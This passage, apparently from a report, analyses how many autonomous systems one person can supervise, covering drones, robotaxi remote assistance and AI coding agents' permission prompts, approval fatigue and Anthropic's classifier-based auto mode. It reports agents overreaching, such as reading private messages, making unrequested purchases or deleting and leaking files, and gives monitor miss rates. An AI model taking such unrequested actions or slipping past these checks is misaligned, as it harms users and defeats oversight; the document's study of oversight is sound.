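Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied the waits that the basic formula leaves out, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). A drone may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, because the supervisor needs time to work out what is going on, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. With an average waiting time of WT per cycle, the formula becomes

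fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

A one-minute wait cuts the fan-out in the example from 11 to 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, people supervised four drones on a military strike mission, with different levels of automation. Including the time drones spent waiting for the supervisor reduced the predicted number one person could handle by up to 67%. The largest source of delay was supervisors losing track of the situation. Even when the software acted on its own unless the supervisor objected, these delays reduced the predicted capacity by 36%. Automation had shortened the queue for the supervisor's attention, but supervisors still had to notice when a drone needed them.

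An operator can't treat the waiting time as a fixed number, because it grows with the fleet. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly around 10 minutes and one minute, a relative of the formula for the approval queue gives these results:

| Drones per supervisor | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 38 seconds |
| 8 | 66% | 65 seconds |
| 9 | 73% | 83 seconds |
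| 11 | 84% | 129 seconds |

In the queueing model, a wait of about one minute corresponds to eight drones, whereas Cummings and Mitchell's formula allows only six. The difference comes from what the supervisor does during the wait. In the queueing model, a drone waits only while the supervisor is helping another one. The formula counts that minute as lost capacity, which is reasonable if the supervisor spends it getting oriented or fails to notice the request. To choose between the two figures, an operator has to find out why its drones wait.

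Whoever sets the number of systems per supervisor also has to decide how much a wait matters. A drone that can hover safely for five minutes loses only time if help takes two minutes to arrive, but a car that stops in a traffic lane for two minutes blocks everyone behind it.

### Where the 70% ceiling comes from

Limiting how busy the supervisor may be also leaves a margin. Each drone in the example takes one minute of attention in every 11, so a supervisor with *n* drones has a utilisation of *n* ÷ 11. A ceiling of 70% allows 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, or seven whole drones. This calculation includes no waiting time. Taking 70% of the six drones from the previous formula would count the same problem twice, because with one-minute waits that supervisor is already busy for only six minutes in every 12.

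The 70% figure goes back at least to David Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload. Its main support in work on autonomous vehicles is an experiment reported in Cummings and Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). In the experiment, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, redirecting them in flight to new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance fell significantly on three objective measures, and participants knew less about what was happening. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting a significant decline in performance. They compared their results with research on air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

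This is reasonable evidence that people need slack, but weaker evidence for 70% in particular. The experiment tested only three fleet sizes, so it could show a decline between 12 and 16 missiles but not exactly where it began. Participants with more missiles were also busier and had more to remember, so memory load may have caused part of the decline. A supervisor who is busy 60% of the time with 40 different drones may perform worse than one who is busy 75% of the time with three.

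Whetten, Goodrich and Guo's simulation suggested that when several operators share a group of robots, they may be more effective below their maximum capacity, but it did not test a 70% limit. The 70% ceiling is best treated as a starting point for planning, which an organisation should then check against its own supervisors' performance. The ceiling also does not address boredom at low utilisation.

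### Experiments with several vehicles

Researchers have obtained very different limits because they gave people different jobs.

In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005), 36 licensed pilots flew simulated missions with one drone and with two. They had to steer each drone along its route, search for targets and watch for system failures, so even a second drone added substantially to their work. An autopilot freed some of their attention, which improved their performance on all the main tasks it affected, including the target search. Audible alerts for system failures also helped.

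Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested one, two and four simulated drones with 12 participants. The study compared manual control with software that proposed an action and waited for consent, and with software that acted unless the participant objected. Some participants received decision aids that were right only 95% of the time. Asking for consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. Under the basic formula, waiting for consent should reduce the fan-out because it takes more of the supervisor's time, but the formula counts only time and omits the mistakes that the supervisor prevents.

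In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Wang, Lewis and colleagues asked people to find victims in a simulated disaster using 4, 8 or 12 ground robots. When participants had to both choose the robots' paths and search the camera images, the team did better with eight robots than with four, but worse with 12. Each robot contributed less as the team grew, and participants reported a higher workload with each increase in team size. An operator that cared only about total output might therefore choose eight robots, while one that needed every robot supervised closely would choose fewer.

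The largest number of systems comes from a DARPA field exercise. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one commander completed missions with a swarm of about 100 air and ground robots at an army training site. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold.

This is consistent with the limit of eight robots in the search experiment. The basic formula assumes that robots are independent and need separate attention, but a swarm commander can order a whole group to surround a building. That order may take a minute for 20 robots, or three seconds each. The commander in the exercise was also a specialist using a system that the team had built, and the exercise did not compare performance across swarm sizes. It shows that one person can get useful work from 100 robots, but not that the same person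 could handle 100 delivery drones that each need separate help.

NASA has been studying the arrangement a delivery company would probably use, in which *m* people share *N* aircraft. *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations* (2021), which NASA researchers worked on, had participants talk through the tasks of supervising a delivery fleet. Such a study can show what information supervisors need before anyone builds the control room, but finding the number of drones at which they start to miss things requires testing people with several fleet sizes and realistic failures.

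For cars, researchers have mostly worked with models. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, calculated that one remote operator could replace 14,840 human drivers if driverless vehicles made up 10% of traffic. The figure is so high because the model assumes operators help only with rare, difficult events. If cars needed help ten times as often, the same operators could support only about a tenth as many cars, before allowing for pooling.

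### Part 108 and drones per flight coordinator

The FAA's proposal for Part 108, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), takes what the agency calls a performance-based approach to commercial drones. It sets the result that an operator must achieve rather than a fixed ratio based on this research. According to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, an operator could not assign a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely under both normal and emergency conditions. The limit would depend on FAA-approved standards.

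The proposal also caps the size of some fleets. An operator's package delivery permit would cover up to 100 active aircraft, but one coordinator could not necessarily supervise all 100.

A single national ratio would be simpler to enforce, but it would treat very different systems alike. An operator whose drones land themselves in bad weather could reasonably assign more drones to each coordinator than an operator whose coordinators must choose the landing sites. The flexible rule, however, adds to the certifier's work, because someone at the FAA has to judge each operator's evidence.

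Emergencies are likely to limit how many systems one person can supervise. A coordinator might supervise 20 drones that each need one minute of attention an hour. In normal weather, this takes 20 minutes an hour, well under the 70% ceiling. Then a storm forces all 20 drones to land, and the coordinator needs a minute to choose a site for each. If the batteries last another eight minutes, the coordinator can choose sites for only eight drones. The operator would have to assign fewer drones to each coordinator, bring in other coordinators quickly or make the drones able to choose safe sites themselves. A test that covered only normal deliveries would not reveal this limit.

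### Waymo's 43 vehicles per agent

The driverless taxi company Waymo has published some of the figures needed to calculate staffing. Its remote assistance agents advise vehicles that request help, but the vehicles keep driving themselves. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. The company had 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles a week.

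3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 vehicles per agent

4,000,000 miles ÷ (70 agents × 168 hours) ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour

Neither number measures fan-out. The 43 vehicles include those that are charging or parked. If moving cars average 15 miles an hour, the weekly mileage implies that only about 1,600 are driving at once, or 23 per agent. Each request goes to someone in a shared pool who is certified for that type of request, so agents don't have their own group of cars to watch. The 70 agents also include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer people are available for routine questions, such as those about blocked roads.

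The missing figure is how much time agents spend answering. Three invented cases, all with 340 miles per agent-hour, show how much depends on it:

| Miles between requests that an agent answers | Time per answer | Agent's utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 1% |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 14% |
| 4 | 30 seconds | 71% |

The same published ratio could therefore describe an agent who is almost idle or one who is above the 70% ceiling.

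Waymo's figures for vehicles and agents aren't enough to estimate how busy its agents are, but its former competitor Cruise disclosed more. In November 2023, Cruise told CNBC that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. Multiplying these figures gives a utilisation of between 0.3 and 0.8. The range is wide, and some of that time may have involved little human work, but Cruise's assistants were probably neither idle nor far beyond their capacity on average.

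### What the companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. All seven companies would not say how often these staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

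Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, said only that the frequency varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility argued that its numbers change quickly and aren't comparable with those of other companies. Waymo explained in its letter to Markey that its cars send many requests as a precaution and resolve the vast majority before an agent replies. A count of requests would therefore make the cars look more dependent on people than they are.

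That is a good reason not to publish the raw count alone, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. Waymo could report how many requests agents answer and how long they spend on them, including time lost on requests that the car then resolves itself. The company keeps detailed figures by city and time of day to plan its staffing. It told Markey that publishing them would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, which may be true. But without them, the public has to trust the company's judgement that it has enough people.

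The letters do show how differently the companies organise the work:

- Zoox tracks how busy its staff are in real time. If necessary, it brings in more people, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available.
- May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks.
- Tesla lets its operators take direct control as a last resort. They can do so at up to 2 mph, or up to 10 mph if the car's driving system grants access.
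- Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but in February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.

Zoox's policy is the most relevant to fan-out because it makes the number of vehicles depend on the number of people available to help them. Tesla's last resort, in which an operator takes control of a car, shows why an average interaction time can mislead. Even if most requests take only a few seconds, that operator can't help other cars until the manoeuvre is over.

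In its letter, Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share has since dropped to about 6% as its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. It did not state whether the total number of interactions fell. Automation could remove the quick requests and leave the slow ones, so that neglect time and interaction time both rise. If requests became half as frequent but took twice as long, staff utilisation would not change.

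Markey's office also criticised the delay in sending information between cars and remote staff. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, which include two in the Philippines. The difference between US and overseas centres matters little for staffing, because it adds only a fifth of a second to a round trip, while an answer takes several seconds. The delay matters more if the scene changes before the advice arrives. The companies respond that the car checks all advice against its current surroundings and rejects anything unsafe.

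They also argue that a car does not need an immediate answer to stay safe. Aurora's truck can pull off the motorway if nobody replies. This makes a staff shortage much less likely to cause a crash, but a vehicle that stops safely can still obstruct others, especially if many stop at once.

### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across San Francisco. People filmed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

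The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that their requests for confirmation came in a spike. A backlog formed, and in some cases slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service in the area and told its cars to pull over.

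Average workload would have been a poor guide to this risk. In an invented fleet of 300 cars with seven agents, roughly Waymo's ratio, each car asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 150 minutes of work an hour, so the agents are busy only 36% of the time. If the questions are spread out, most cars get an answer almost immediately. If all 300 cars ask in the same minute, the agents are still busy for only 36% of the hour, but they need about 21 minutes to answer them all, and the average car waits more than ten.

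Sharing agents between cities helps with this kind of surge. If 70 agents were free to take the same 300 questions, they would finish in just over two minutes. But some would be busy with other cities, and a car that had passed one dark junction might soon need help at another. Sharing agents does little if the cause, such as a faulty software update, affects every city.

The waiting cars can also create more work. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent might have to move one car before advising the next, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. The fan-out formula has the same weakness because it assumes that help for one vehicle does not depend on the state of another.

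Waymo said the confirmation requests came from a cautious policy set during its early operations, which had worked in smaller power cuts but needed changes for its current size. It decided to give cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should prevent the same surge without additional staff, though people would make fewer checks. It wouldn't necessarily help in an earthquake or flood, when cars might need help with different problems. To plan for those, an operator would need to know how many requests could arrive in the worst ten minutes and how long the cars could safely wait.

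### When the advice is wrong

A remote agent's fast answer is useful only if it is correct. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, which has not yet determined the probable cause.

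Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt that cars reject dangerous advice. The doubt is justified when a car requests a fact it can't determine confidently, as it did here. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but this car had no reliable information to check the answer against. It had correctly stopped, and the human's answer led it to continue.

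The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. So far there is no evidence for either explanation. The agent was working in Michigan, not at one of the overseas centres. The preliminary report gives no figure for the delay and does not establish whether the agent was busy or tired. Other drivers made the same mistake. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including four human-driven cars that passed it while the Waymo car was standing still.

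A company can't solve this problem just by hiring more agents. If 70 agents each answer 20 questions an hour and get one in 1,000 wrong, the fleet receives about 1.4 wrong answers an hour. Having 140 agents answer the same number of questions would halve each agent's workload, but it would reduce wrong answers only if haste was causing them. Having a second agent confirm every answer about a school bus would catch some mistakes, but it would double the staff time for those questions. In the drone example at the start of this section, doubling the interaction time for every request would reduce the fan-out from 11 to 6.

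## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

Remote assistants for driverless cars get occasional requests for help, but people who use an AI coding agent may get a request before almost every step. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Before an action that could have side effects, the software around the model can pause the agent and display a permission prompt, which shows the command and lets the user allow or refuse it.

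The time this takes depends on how closely the user reads. Reviewing 200 prompts a day takes about 17 minutes at five seconds each, or 3 hours and 20 minutes at a minute each. Five seconds is enough to recognise a familiar command, but opening a script to see what it would do can easily take a minute. At the slower pace, a developer running five such agents at once would need more than 16 hours a day. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include among their concerns failures in which oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

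As permission prompts accumulate, many users read them less carefully, a decline called approval fatigue, or turn them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. About 62% of users have either bypassed the prompts altogether or turned off prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

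Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether users notice dangerous commands, researchers have to show them some.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran such a test to compare users with its "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands.

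The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
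| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the classifier alone would have caught, and a person would have to answer every prompt to catch them. If people and the classifier made mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught six, which suggests that these commands were harder for people too.

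It also matters whether the classifier or the user makes the final decision. If the classifier only referred suspicious commands to users, and users judged them as these testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 and stop 137. That is slightly fewer than they would stop with no classifier, because they would never see the other six. A warning from the classifier would presumably make people look more carefully, but the experiment did not test that.

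Detection was also lower later in a session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's detection rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click fastest reach 50 prompts soonest, so some of the apparent fatigue may come from a larger share of hasty testers late in the sessions. Anthropic does not report whether it adjusted for this.

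### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it published the results in an article that announced auto mode would become the default and promoted it as a way to get more work out of the agent. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were.

The testers were also working on somebody else's code with nothing to lose. A developer who knows which database holds the customers' orders would probably be quicker to notice a command that deletes it. But the testers knew they were being assessed, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what users catch in their own projects. Still, users would have to catch more than six times as large a share as these testers did to match the classifier's result.

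Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which is a more serious gap. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones, but it would have been useless because it would have blocked the safe ones too.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-alarm rate from an earlier test. The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, set to block uncertain cases, checks each action, and a slower stage reasons about the actions it flags. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%. Adding the second stage reduced the rate to 0.4%. At that rate, someone whose agent sends 200 harmless actions a day to the classifier would average less than one false alarm a day. When one occurs, the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

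The second stage also cleared some actions that it should have blocked. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the fast filter alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. These results can't simply fill the gap in the August experiment, because Anthropic has since changed the classifier. In Apollo Research's tests with synthetic malicious actions, for example, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier.

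Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment less strongly than it seems to, because users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions but three in 100 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall (0.072% of sessions against 0.063%).

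The evidence shows that a permission prompt doesn't ensure a careful human check, but it doesn't show that a classifier is better than a person who reads the prompts carefully. In the earlier article, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for such people, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### People do better with a different kind of prompt

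In another experiment, people caught far more. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other 7 went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

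Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and still let through 94% of the necessary ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

Their task differed from the testers'. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while a coding agent's prompt shows a command that the user has to interpret. Seven of the 18 requests deserved a refusal, so participants had a reason to stay alert, and the session ended long before the 50th prompt. Participants also didn't need technical knowledge to decide whether they wanted a lounge pass. Some of the "overreach" was debatable. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and approving that call doesn't suggest inattention.

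The comparison suggests that people are much better at judging whether they want something than at recognising a dangerous command in a long series of routine ones. It also makes it hard to give a single human detection rate for permission prompts.

### Why an agent's request is hard to judge

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) blames weak oversight on the design of agents. The user has to supervise the agent while trying to finish a piece of work. To judge one request properly, the user needs to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the action could affect. That information is scattered through a long record that grows faster than anyone can read it. After many routine requests, people answer quickly and by habit, and they struggle to switch to careful thought when an unusual one appears.

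Public incident reports give this argument some support. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what it will do. People mostly write public reports when something has gone wrong, so these figures can't show how often review succeeds.

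Even careful developers tend to review the code an agent writes more closely than the actions it takes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss such actions, because an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code. Developers who were aware of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who were not, perhaps because they used agents more. The survey relied on volunteers' self-reports, so it can't establish why.

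Mitchell and colleagues also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", arguing that people who rely on agents lose the skills they need to check those agents. They worry that if a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the training will reward confident summaries that discourage questions. The 17% to 5% decline fits the idea that attention fades within a session. The feedback loop between approvals and training is a plausible risk, but they infer it from other research and don't measure it.

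One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people can evaluate what a search engine returns, whereas an agent asks them to authorise an action partway through a longer plan, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. There is some evidence that people do adapt. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. Whether they step in at the right moments is a separate question, which the next section addresses with research on vigilance.

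### When another request makes the system less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of why making an agent ask about every action as a precaution could backfire. In the model, an automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the guard sends the rest to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

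The reviewer in the model gets tired. After *n* reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews that the person can do before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, catches half of the dangerous ones by the 50th, and is down to 20% from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can now get through in two ways. If the guard escalates too little, it lets some of them run by itself. If it escalates too much, the reviewer is tired by the time a dangerous action arrives. Every harmless action sent for review uses up attention and prevents nothing. Turan ran the model on 125 sample actions, chosen to include many hard cases:

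| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, a reviewer who saw everything would let more danger through than one who saw about two-thirds of the actions.

The conclusion depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to the behaviour of real people. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be safest. The model also leaves out rest, though someone who sees 125 requests over a week might recover between them. Turan alone labelled the actions, and AI models playing three different reviewers labelled them again to test how far opinions differ. Turan claims only the shape of the result, and the percentages should not guide anyone's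 settings.

The Anthropic experiment partly tests the assumption. Real testers did get worse, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. For people like them, cutting the number of prompts would save a great deal of time but might at best bring them back to 17%. Making them reliable reviewers would also require prompts that people can understand and a reason to read them.

### Code review when output doubles

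Developers are more used to reviewing finished code than approving commands, and they have better tools for it, but the work can still overwhelm them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

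The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the tenth month, output per engineer had roughly doubled and AI had written about 90% of the changes. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
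|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew, so the number without human review rose faster than their share. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number without human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number approved without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and most of the extra pull requests were approved quickly or went to machines.

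An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless, because some changes are fine as they are. He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on spending on AI tools.

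Human review was clearly scarce in this case, and AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion, which supports the bottleneck claim. But output still doubled because the company allowed more changes through without human review, which weakens the claim. A shortage of reviewers can slow an organisation down only if it requires human review.

### Doctors, targeting officers and radiologists

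Doctors have dealt with something like permission prompts for decades. Prescribing software interrupts them with warnings, such as an interaction between two drugs, which they can override. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 of these alerts in outpatient care and found that doctors overrode 53% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half to be appropriate. A high override rate is therefore partly a sign of fatigue and partly of poor alerts, and the same is probably true of the 97% approval rate for coding agents.

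Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the cause of alert fatigue among 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and also less likely as more of the reminders were repeats. Their acceptance of a newly introduced reminder did not decline over time. These results suggest that people tire of uninformative repetition more than of alerts themselves, so removing repeated prompts may help more than spacing them out.

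For military targets, the public evidence is much weaker and the stakes are much higher. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported on an Israeli system called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, even though they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

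No published log of approval times can settle the dispute. If the officers' account is accurate, 20 seconds was long enough to confirm the target's sex but not to weigh the intelligence against a person. That check would miss every case in which the system had marked the wrong man. An approval time is informative only with a description of what the approver had to verify.

The strongest evidence that machines can direct human attention well comes from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists still read the mammograms that scored 10, but only one read the rest, with the software's score available.

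The number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. The radiologists still found more cancers in the AI group, 338 against 262, with a similar rate of false alarms (1.5% against 1.4%). The trial also tracked cancers that appeared between screenings, which can be ones the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

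MASAI supports using risk to decide how much human attention a case gets. It gives less support to removing people from low-risk cases, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Radiologists also had the image and the training to interpret it, whereas users of coding agents often lack both the information and the time to judge an action. The MASAI researchers could learn from later diagnoses whether the triage worked, but few companies follow up the actions that their agents took without approval.

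### Choosing which actions reach a person

Asking a person is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption:

net benefit of a review = *p* × *d* × *H* − *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *d* is the chance that the person catches it, *H* is the cost of the harm and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose one routine command in 10,000 would do $50,000 of damage, and reading the prompt takes a minute of a developer's time, worth $1. If the developer catches 13.6% of harmful commands, the review prevents an average of $0.68 of damage, which is less than it costs. If a command touches the live database and has a one in 500 chance of doing the same damage, the review prevents an average of $13.60. If a clearer prompt raised detection to 80%, even the routine review would be worthwhile, because it would prevent an average of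 $4 of damage.

Designers can therefore ask people for approval less often, help them make better decisions, or both. The table compares the main approaches for an agent that takes 200 actions a day. The numbers are invented, except for the 17 flagged actions, which are based on the 8.5% false-alarm rate of Anthropic's fast filter.

| Approach | What the person reviews | Time a day | What can get past |
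|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 200 prompts, 1 minute each | 3 h 20 min | Anything a tired reader overlooks |
| Hold changes for a final review | 5 sets of changes, 6 minutes each | 30 min | Effects that nobody can undo |
| Approve plans | 10 plans, 4 minutes each | 40 min | Actions that depart from the plan |
| Set fixed limits | 40 prompts outside the limits, 1 minute each | 40 min | Harm within the limits |
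| Escalate what an automated check flags | 17 actions, 2 minutes each | 34 min | Harm that the check misses or the person approves |

Holding an agent's changes for later review works well for files. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that stores the changes separately until the user accepts them, so the user can see which files changed instead of having to predict the effects of a command. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The system still prompts the user for access to sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. It can't hold back an email or a payment. A user in a hurry might also skim the final review.

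Plans give people something more meaningful to judge than individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. This shows that they don't approve everything by reflex, but not that they are better at finding danger in plans, because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different approach. The agent also may not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, which is risky if nothing checks the agent's actions against the plan.

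Fixed limits mean that a tired user has fewer actions to judge. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, since version control lets the user reverse the edits. A limit can also forbid an action completely. Limits that fit the task are hard to set. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), software chose the permissions for each task. One classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another did so in 11%. Those tasks would fail if the limits were enforced. Users who encounter these failures may turn the limits off.

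Users may not set firm limits for themselves either. Another group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. This left most decisions for later, when they approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. They blocked 97 of 245 overreaching actions (40%), compared with about 60% for people who reviewed each action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because Yan recruited some of this group later, but it gives reason to doubt that people who write their own rules will be safer.

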